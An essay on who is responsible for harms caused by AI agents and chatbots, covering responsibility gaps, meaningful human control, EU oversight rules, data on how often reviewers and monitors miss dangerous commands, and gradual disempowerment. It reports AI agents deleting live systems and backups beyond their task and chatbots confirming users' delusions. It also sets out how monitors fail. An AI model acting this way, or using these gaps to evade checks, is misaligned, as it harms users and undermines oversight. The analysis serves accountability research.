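The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed nearly 200 people, shows that people can still be to blame for a harm when many contributed to it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, recounts that a crew member had gone to sleep and left the ferry's doors open, that nobody checked them, and that the designers had not installed lights that might have alerted the captain. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how much each was responsible for.

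People under pressure to name somebody may choose the person nearest the accident, a mistake that Porter and colleagues warned against. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank,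 which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident identified systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators had made things worse, but they acted on misleading information in a control room that other people had designed, at a plant where managers had ignored recurring blockages and told staff to cut corners when testing valves.

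The payroll firm's administrator could easily end up in the same position. Medsker and Virmani argue that this happened to an engineer at Amazon in December 2025. By their account, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a fault in a cost-tracking service, but instead deleted the live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called it "user error" because the engineer's permissions were too broad, and that was probably one cause. However, Amazon required two people to approve such changes and had never extended this rule to its agents. Amazon was developer, deployer and employer at once, so it had more opportunities to prevent the outage than the engineer did.

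Companies can also shift responsibility to users before anything goes wrong. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, give the example of the small notice telling ChatGPT users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. They still agree that courts were right to penalise lawyers who submitted false information from AI. A lawyer has a professional duty to check citations and the means to do it, but the administrator who asked the agent to free some storage may have had no practical way to check what it was about to delete.

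### The argument that no one is responsible

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines sometimes leave nobody to blame, whereas so far there has always been somebody, even if it was hard to say who. He started from how responsibility normally passes from a product's maker to its user. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down their house is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Users learn from an instruction manual what to expect from a product, and this gives them control over it.

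No manual can do this for a machine that keeps changing its behaviour as it learns. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings after installation, and the building's operators did not control the lift's behaviour either. Such a machine has to try things that may not work to learn, so some errors are unavoidable even when the engineers have done their jobs well.

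This argument applies only partly to today's AI systems. A model's weights usually stay the same while customers use it, so unlike the lift, it does not rewrite itself. But engineers still can't predict how a model will behave by inspecting its weights, and agents act in places their developers can't see, which Matthias also counted as a loss of control.

Matthias considered the reply that manufacturers know how their machines behave on average, and rejected it because a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. That is true, but a developer can make a responsible decision about release without such a guarantee. If a company knows that its agent wipes backups in 2% of runs, it deserves blame for selling the agent without a warning, even though it can't predict which customer will suffer. Matthias conceded something close to this in a footnote, saying that a lift's maker might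 be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if such a weapon commits a war crime, neither its programmer nor the commanding officer controlled the decision, and punishing a machine is pointless. Matthias thought it unrealistic for society to give up learning machines and wanted morality and law to adapt, but Sparrow concluded that armies should not use weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for their killings. On Sparrow's view, a developer that says nobody can control its system has given a reason not to release it.

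In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think both men were too narrow in considering only blame, or "culpability", and describe three other gaps. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their decisions to each other, as when a doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system produced a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from public bodies, which may have handed the work to private contractors. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm, when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent it, or lack the skill or motivation to do so. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes reducing her product's harm to users is not her job.

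Those distinctions matter because a developer can address the other gaps even if nobody is to blame. It can keep records that explain its decisions, show them to a regulator, and give a named manager the job of looking for dangerous failures. The developer can do all of this without predicting exactly what the system will do.

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include new technological entities. People may well change how they respond to machines, but even if the unpaid workers could sensibly be angry at the agent, it couldn't pay them. They would still need to know which people or companies owed them something.

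Others accept the gap and think it can be harmless. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* even argues that some gaps are welcome. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that if a hiring program ignores women's applications, a programmer may be able to stop it from happening again without anyone being punished. That works once someone has found the fault and has a reason to fix it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that, before then, people who expect to escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of the disagreement to older disputes about how much reactions such as resentment matter to responsibility, so new facts about AI are unlikely to end it.

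### Blame for the launch

Another reply is that someone is to blame for an earlier choice, even though nobody controlled the machine at the moment of harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew he might have one and could have stayed at home, which is enough to make him responsible. By the same reasoning, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians.

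The chapter treats the user as the most obvious culprit, such as the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the occupant of a self-driving car. This risks blaming the people Elish worries about. A car's occupant may know that self-driving cars sometimes hit cyclists but have no idea how often this one does. The developer made its choice earlier and with far better information, so the argument should apply at least as strongly to the developer.

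It works well for the payroll example if the company saw the agent delete backups in tests. It also works if the company never ran the tests, because ignorance doesn't excuse someone who should have known. A driver who runs a red light is still responsible even if he didn't know the rule.

The argument fails when the harm was unforeseeable, and the chapter concedes that there may then be a gap. How often this happens depends on how precisely a developer has to foresee the harm. A reasonable standard is that the developer could have foreseen the kind of harm, such as an agent deleting data that its user wanted to keep. If foreseeing that "something might go wrong" were enough, every inventor would be to blame for every accident. If the developer had to foresee the exact command that wiped the payroll firm's records, almost everybody would be excused.

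That standard suits cars and weapons, which can go wrong in a limited number of ways. It is less helpful for a general-purpose model that thousands of companies will use for their own purposes. A developer that searches diligently may still miss an entire kind of harm, and it does not deserve blame for that. It might still be at fault for releasing the model so widely before anyone knew what it could do, but only if a slower release was possible and would probably have revealed the problem.

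A second exception covers launches that were justified. If human administrators lose a client's records once in every 10,000 jobs and the agent does so once in every 100,000, then over a million jobs the agent loses records 10 times instead of 100. The company foresaw roughly 10 losses and released the agent anyway, but blaming the company seems wrong if it had no practical way to make the agent safer. Similarly, the driver with epilepsy might not deserve blame if he was taking a dying child to hospital and had no other way to get there.

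Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more careful version of this defence by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and people accept this as long as the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and fails as rarely as technically feasible. The condition about each person matters because if all 10 of the agent's losses fell on small firms whose records had previously been safe, those firms would be worse off despite the better average.

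Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what still has to be established. Engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but it is an open question whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. So a developer can't simply declare that its launch was justified. Somebody has to examine its estimates of benefit and risk, and whether it could have reduced the risk further. The best time to do this is before release, when the developer can't yet choose its estimates to fit what happened.

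### Answering without blame

Even a blameless developer may owe people an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck and no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would still be appalling if the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that he must answer to the family because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. He may only need to explain what happened, show that he took proper care and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". It differs from strict liability in requiring an explanation rather than payment.

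When this form of responsibility is applied to AI, too many people are responsible rather than too few. If a self-driving lorry kills someone, the software engineers, the testers, the staff who checked that it complied with regulations and the user may all have to answer for the death. Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise this form of responsibility. Some hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgement, which would excuse the unlucky driver. But a release reflects the developer's judgement, so even on that narrower view the developer can be asked to explain it.

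Even if everyone is answerable, the workers need to know whom to ask first. After the deletion, they should probably ask the payroll firm, which can tell them what it asked the agent to do and what access it gave. The payroll firm can then question the developer. Before release, no payroll firm has given the agent access and no administrator has given it instructions, so any questions about the agent have to go to the developer.

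## Can people really control the AI systems they are asked to oversee?

Human supervision can stop an AI agent from wiping backups only if the supervisor can change what the agent does in time, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. A developer asked how it will prevent such a deletion may answer that a person will be in charge, but the payroll firm's administrator was in charge when the agent deleted the wage records.

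### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners faced this problem in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once launched. The campaign group Article 36 argued for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, so that humans, not computers, control decisions about killing and remain morally responsible for them. The phrase won wide support among governments and scholars, although nobody had worked out in detail what it required. Some wanted a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happened, while others thought it was enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing targeting procedures.

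Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They point out that a person can be "in the loop" and still only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They built on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may fail the first condition because his phobia stops him from going out to help someone in the street, even though he knows he should. A victim of brainwashing may meet the first condition but fail the second, because the reasons he responds to are someone else's.

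Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful control from this view. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, and to be disposed to do so in situations that haven't come up yet. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

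Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helped to design or use the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly what a weapon can't do but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon. No one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

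### An agent that meets only one condition

Suppose the company in the payroll example improves its agent until it handles storage sensibly. When an administrator asks for more space, the agent clears temporary files, leaves anything that looks like the only copy of a record, and asks before deleting anything near payday. When testers change these facts one at a time, the agent changes its behaviour to match, which is good evidence of tracking. But the engineers know the agent can't recognise an unlabelled backup, and they assume customers check their labels. The administrator accepts that she answers for the agent's work but believes it recognises every backup. The agent therefore mostly meets the tracking condition but fails the tracing condition.

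A cruder agent could delete the largest files that nobody has opened for a month. It meets the tracing condition if a senior manager at the company understands this, knows that customers will blame her if it goes wrong, and signs the release. But it fails the tracking condition, because she wants it to spare anything that people depend on, and it would delete the wage records whether 40,000 people needed them or nobody did.

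The cruder agent is more dangerous, but its problem is easier to deal with before release because a forum can question the manager, who knows the answer. The better agent's test report would be excellent, and people might discover the misunderstanding about labels only after somebody lost their data.

Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, because it serves her purposes and she understands what it will do. They also leave open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them, since both vary with the setting. They think a healthcare robot, for example, should respond more to a person's distress than a shop robot should. Their account therefore sets no threshold for developers to meet, but it suggests that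 before release they should be asked for tests that vary the morally important facts, and for a named person who knows the results and accepts that she will have to answer for them.

Tracing is especially hard for a general-purpose model. If thousands of customers connect it to tools the developer has never seen, perhaps nobody can understand its possible effects. One remedy in the paper is to keep a system out of situations it can't handle, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists. A developer could similarly restrict where its agent may work, but would then have a less useful product to sell.

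### Control, oversight and what each needs in advance

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, terms that regulators and companies often use interchangeably. In the paper, control means operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's use. Oversight either happens at the level of management and policy or reviews what the system has already done. It detects failures, repairs the damage, or gives people an incentive to avoid future failures. For example, a setting that keeps an AI agent out of a backup folder is control, and a weekly review of what the agent deleted is oversight. Oversight prevents harm only when it leads to some form of control. If a test shows that the agent deletes backups, someone still has to change the agent or its permissions to prevent further deletions.

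To control an AI system, developers need to have in place before release either limits that a machine can enforce or a person who can judge each case as it arises. A car's fuel injection system runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers understand it well enough to set its limits in advance. An AI agent doing office work operates in surroundings that nobody has fully described, so any list of limits will have gaps.

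Oversight requires people who understand the system and have logs or other tools to detect its failures. They can repair the resulting harm only if it is reversible. Manheim and Homewood want developers to design all this along with the rest of the system, and they note that some researchers want it in place before a frontier model's training begins.

They also propose that developers document each method of supervision, including the risk it addresses, the conditions it depends on and the ways it can fail. Stating that there is a human in the loop would not be enough. For human approval of deletions, the company would have to write that the method works only if the administrator can see which files the agent is about to delete and has time to check them, and that she may get used to clicking "yes". A plan can also go out of date. If a self-driving car relies on a passenger to take over in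 heavy rain, the plan fails when the passengers are children.

### Article 14 and its critics

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This category includes many uses in hiring and credit scoring, but probably not an agent that tidies storage. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

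Those measures must let the overseer understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

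Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That is a weak safeguard, because people who know about a bias can still have it. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes oversight is effective without offering evidence or clearly defining what it requires.

Ben Green (2021), now a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded from the evidence on human performance that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Part of the problem is workload. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says that overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

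Green's more serious criticism is that these policies can do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, appoint an official to check its output, and then blame the official for its mistakes. This is Elish's moral crumple zone, but created in advance by policy. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. Under the same approach, a developer would have to provide evidence about the human supervisors before releasing an AI system.

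### How often reviewers catch a dangerous action

Much of the evidence on people who supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its agent for writing software, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

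More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. The reasons for interrupting provide little evidence about safety. In 32% of interruptions the user was supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these users were paying attention, but the figures don't measure whether they would have noticed a dangerous action.

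Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users miss dangerous ones. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands actually ran.

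Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of commands caught by only about half a percentage point.

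Anthropic was using this study to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, and an engineer guarding her employer's live database might be more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% could also partly reflect who was left late in a session, if the people who reached 50 requests were the fastest clickers. But even at the early rate of 17%, about five in six dangerous commands got through, and reviewers would have to catch several times that share in their real jobs for approval to be a reliable safeguard.

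Among flagged sessions from real use, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because an AI model graded the sessions and users may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

The rejected plans are more encouraging because the users who rejected them were at least reading them, even if some no doubt did so because they disliked the style. People may supervise an agent better when it asks them about a few decisions they can understand than when it asks about hundreds of separate commands.

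### How many reviewers would it take?

Even perfect reviewers would struggle with the volume. Suppose a large developer runs 30,000 agents at once, each agent takes 20 consequential actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action, though a complicated software change would probably take longer. The agents would take 600,000 consequential actions an hour, which would take 5,000 hours to review. The developer would therefore need 5,000 people reviewing at every moment, day and night. That would require 21,000 reviewers working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for breaks and holidays.

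The developer could review a random 1% of the actions, which would need only 50 people at a time, but each bad action would then have a 99% chance of going unreviewed. Alternatively, it could review only the irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took through its public interface were irreversible. If the same share applied here, 40 people at a time could review all of them.

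| Actions reviewed | Number per hour | Reviewers at any moment | Chance of catching a given bad action, if reviewers never err | The same, if they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 13.6% |
| A random 1% | 6,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.14% |
| Irreversible ones only | 4,800 | 40 | 100% if irreversible, otherwise 0% | 13.6% if irreversible, otherwise 0% |

The last column is the share of actions that people review multiplied by the share of bad ones they recognise. Manheim and Homewood suggest a similar rough measure, which also multiplies by the share of failures that someone corrects. At the detection rate from Anthropic's experiment, random sampling would catch about one in 735 bad actions.

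Sampling is better at catching repeated mistakes than single disasters. If the agents make the same mistake 100 times, a reviewer who checks a random 1% of their actions and never misses an error has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. This is useful when each mistake only misplaces a file, but if the first one wipes out a payroll, the review would probably come too late to prevent the harm.

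Reviewing only irreversible actions looks like the best tradeoff in the table, but that depends on the estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible. A Claude model made that estimate from individual actions, some of which may have been simulated, and consequential actions are probably harder to undo than average ones. If 10% were irreversible, the developer would need 500 reviewers. A program also has to sort the actions first, and reviewers won't see any irreversible action it labels as harmless.

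### Control without approving every action

Anthropic concludes that people should be "in a position to intervene when it matters", and it opposes rules requiring them to approve every action. A company that sells agents has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) adds that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than letting its abilities determine it. A developer can make a very capable agent that is allowed to do very little.

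The most dependable way to control an AI agent is to limit its permissions. If a payroll agent has no password for the backups, it can't delete them through its normal access, even if nobody is watching. But an agent needs some permissions to be useful, and it can do harm with those. For example, an agent that can pay wages can pay the wrong people. Users also loosen limits that slow them down. Anthropic found that 5% of active users of one version of Claude Code had given it standing permission to run any command, and another 43% had set rules that were nearly as broad.

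Automated monitoring can cover every action and doesn't get tired, but at this scale its misses add up. If one in 100,000 of the 600,000 hourly actions is dangerous, a check that catches 89% still lets through about 16 a day. It may also miss the same kind of mistake every time. Outside testers from Apollo Research helped Anthropic find attacks that its check missed, and after the company strengthened the check, the miss rate on their deliberately difficult tests fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A monitor also needs someone responsible for it. If no one at the company knows what it tends to miss, the company has the same tracing problem with the monitor that it had with the agent.

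A developer can also make actions reversible, for example by having the agent hold files for 30 days before deleting them. The administrator can then undo a mistake if somebody notices it in time, as banks do when they reverse fraudulent payments. But no one can recall a secret once an agent has published it, and some harm happens before anyone can fix the mistake. If the payroll firm restores the wage records a week after payday, 40,000 people will still have gone a week without their wages.

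Finally, someone can have the authority to stop the agents. This is the safeguard that can deal with a failure nobody predicted, but it can't undo harm already done. In the example, a supervisor might need a minute to understand an alarm and halt all 30,000 agents, and they take 10,000 consequential actions in that minute. She also has to be willing to halt them. An employee who stops a payroll run on payday because of a false alarm will have to justify the decision, so she may wait for more evidence when she ought to act. Stopping partway can also cause problems, such as leaving half the staff unpaid.

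The company can test much of this before release. It can run the agent on copies of a customer's files, introduce a fault without warning the supervisor, and time how long she takes to notice and stop the agent. If she takes four minutes and the agent can empty the backup folder in ten seconds, the stop button does not protect the backups.

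## If human agency is shrinking, does that excuse the developer?

A developer could turn a useless stop button into a defence. It could argue that nobody can supervise agents this fast, and that people are losing control of their own decisions, their institutions and the race to build AI as well. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A person or organisation is responsible for an outcome only as far as it controls that outcome.
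2. Human control over AI and its effects is diminishing.
3. So human responsibility for AI and its effects is diminishing, including the developer's.

The evidence for the second premise concerns individual users, whole societies and the developers themselves, and its quality varies a lot.

### People who let a chatbot decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They count an AI system as disempowering someone if it gives them false beliefs, or leads them to judge or act in ways that don't fit their own values. They don't count losing a skill by itself, so a sailor who has GPS isn't disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

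Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation could disempower the person. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated this risk in the rest from none to severe. Patients run a similar risk with doctors, who control their treatment and much of what they know about their own health, but it does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

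The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs of actual effects on users. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message drafted by Claude and immediately regretting it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

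These figures could be too low, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never go back to tell it. They could also be too high. Severe cases are so rare that if the rating model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases it counted. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which isn't precise enough to rule out that error rate. The study also covers only one company's product and can't follow a person from one conversation to the next.

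The evidence that control is diminishing comes from a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over that period, even within the riskiest topics, but the researchers can't tell why. Vulnerable people may have become more likely to leave ratings, or more comfortable talking about their problems. The study is therefore good evidence that chatbots put some people's control at risk, but only weak evidence that people in general are losing it. Even a small share of conversations can involve many people. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

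### Institutions that stop needing people

Experts disagreed about the future of human control before anyone was using today's AI agents. For *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts how much control people would have over important decisions by 2035. The 540 respondents were technologists, business and policy leaders, academics and activists, according to The Living Library's *The Future of Human Agency*. Some feared that people were losing the ability to decide anything without machines, while others expected new rules and habits to solve the problems, as they had with earlier technologies. Pew Research Center calls the exercise a nonscientific canvassing of a nonrandom sample, so it can't show what proportion of experts held either view.

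Between December 2024 and February 2025, Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked another nonrandom sample of experts how AI might change what it means to be human. The Center Square's *Elon poll* reports on a survey of 1,005 Americans, more than half of whom expected AI to do more harm than good over the next ten years to core human capacities, including people's sense of individual agency. But people could hold these expectations whether or not control was really shrinking.

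*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how a whole society might lose control without any AI system rebelling. It starts by observing that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so companies have to produce what ordinary people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to fund schools and extend the vote.

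Human agency begins to shrink when AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people. Companies that insist on human workers or close human oversight lose business to those that don't. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make things for them. The government comes to rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages. In a hypothetical country where taxes on wages supply 80% of government revenue, a government that neglects its schools until wages fall by a tenth loses 8% of its revenue. If taxes on wages supply only 5%, it loses 0.5%.

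Automated police and armies then remove another check, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture also changes, because AI systems could spread harmful ideologies without living followers. The need for such followers has always limited the damage these ideologies could do.

People might try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for example by voting for a government that taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for income, and it would no longer depend on their taxes, which would give it new power over them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

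*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while companies still need people for many jobs, workers and taxpayers keep much of their bargaining power. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, although it was already one when it found the oil and its oil industry did not replace its voters' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich while losing influence, so prosperity alone would not prove them wrong. But their mechanism is a forecast, and the stable share of income they report for American workers suggests its first step had not yet happened on a large scale.

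### Developers in a race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Anthropic also warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

Anthropic's own 80% figure measures who writes the code, not who decides what to build. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review had become the bottleneck, so people were still checking enough of the code to slow the work down. According to The Decoder, Anthropic described several possible futures and placed itself on a path where AI makes companies far more productive while humans keep control of the direction. By its own account, then, Anthropic had delegated a great deal of work but still controlled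 its direction.

Competition is more plausibly outside developers' control. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards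 alone.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when all of its leading competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It doesn't promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, where keeping the old promise would have required the greatest sacrifice. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its word.

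In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises the letter as arguing that no company or country can slow things down alone. The letter's text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is more careful. It describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, who signed it and works at OpenAI, wrote that no individual actor is "willing" to stop alone, but a company that is unwilling to stop still controls whether it stops.

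### Responsibility when control is limited

Having less control over a system plausibly reduces a developer's blame for what it does, but it doesn't reduce the developer's duties before release. Someone about to roll a boulder down a hill has to check whether anybody is standing below because they won't be able to control it once it is moving. Likewise, if developers have less control over their systems after release than they used to, they have more to establish before releasing them.

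Liability doesn't always depend on control either, since one party may have to pay for what another did. Kiener's unlucky lorry driver still has to answer to the child's family. So if the argument succeeds, it reduces the developer's share of blame but not the developer's other obligations.

Even for blame, it matters how the developer lost control. Suppose a company has enough engineers to review 500 software changes a day, and its agents produce 500. It then adds agents until they produce 5,000. If it waits for the engineers to review every change, it has a long queue but as much control as before. If it lets the other 4,500 through unread, it can't excuse a disaster by saying that nobody could have reviewed so many. It is responsible because it chose earlier how many agents to run and what to do with their unreviewed work, like a driver who sets out knowing he might have a seizure.

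A developer has a better excuse if it had no reason to expect the loss of control, for example because an agent escaped through a flaw in a barrier that outside experts had tested and approved. Once the developer knows about the flaw, it can't use the same excuse for the next escape.

### Where the lost control goes

One person's loss of control can be another's gain, but the second premise treats "human control" as a single quantity that rises or falls for everyone together. When someone asks Claude whether to leave her husband and does what it recommends, she gives up some control over her life. Some of that control passes to the people who decided how Claude should answer such questions.

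The people who build and release a chatbot can't direct each conversation, and most of them will never know that a particular user exists, but they can influence how often conversations go wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and its developer can choose between a version that severely misleads 76,000 people a day and one that severely misleads 38,000. If the developer knows both rates and releases the worse version to save money, it has chosen to severely mislead another 38,000 people every day.

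A developer's incentives may favour a chatbot that disempowers its users. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A company that trained its chatbot only to earn good ratings might therefore make the problem worse. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They used a "preference model", which developers train to predict the answers that people prefer, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. This changed the share of disempowering replies very little. So Anthropic's ordinary training signal did not seem to encourage the behaviour, but it did little to prevent it.

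Users keep some responsibility, because they usually asked for the advice and most competent adults are free to take bad advice. A man who has a chatbot write all his love letters can hardly blame the developer if he later feels like a fraud. But someone in a psychotic episode, whose delusions the chatbot calls "CONFIRMED", may have lost the ability to judge its answers, and the developer could have trained it to respond differently. Her loss of control is a reason to expect more of the developer, especially now that Anthropic's researchers have measured how often such conversations occur.

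The same reasoning applies less well to citizens. If people lose influence over their government because it no longer needs their taxes, AI companies might gain some of that influence through their wealth, but it might also go to officials, the owners of other companies, or nobody in particular. Only someone who gained control, or helped take it from others, would bear more responsibility.

### When competition is an excuse

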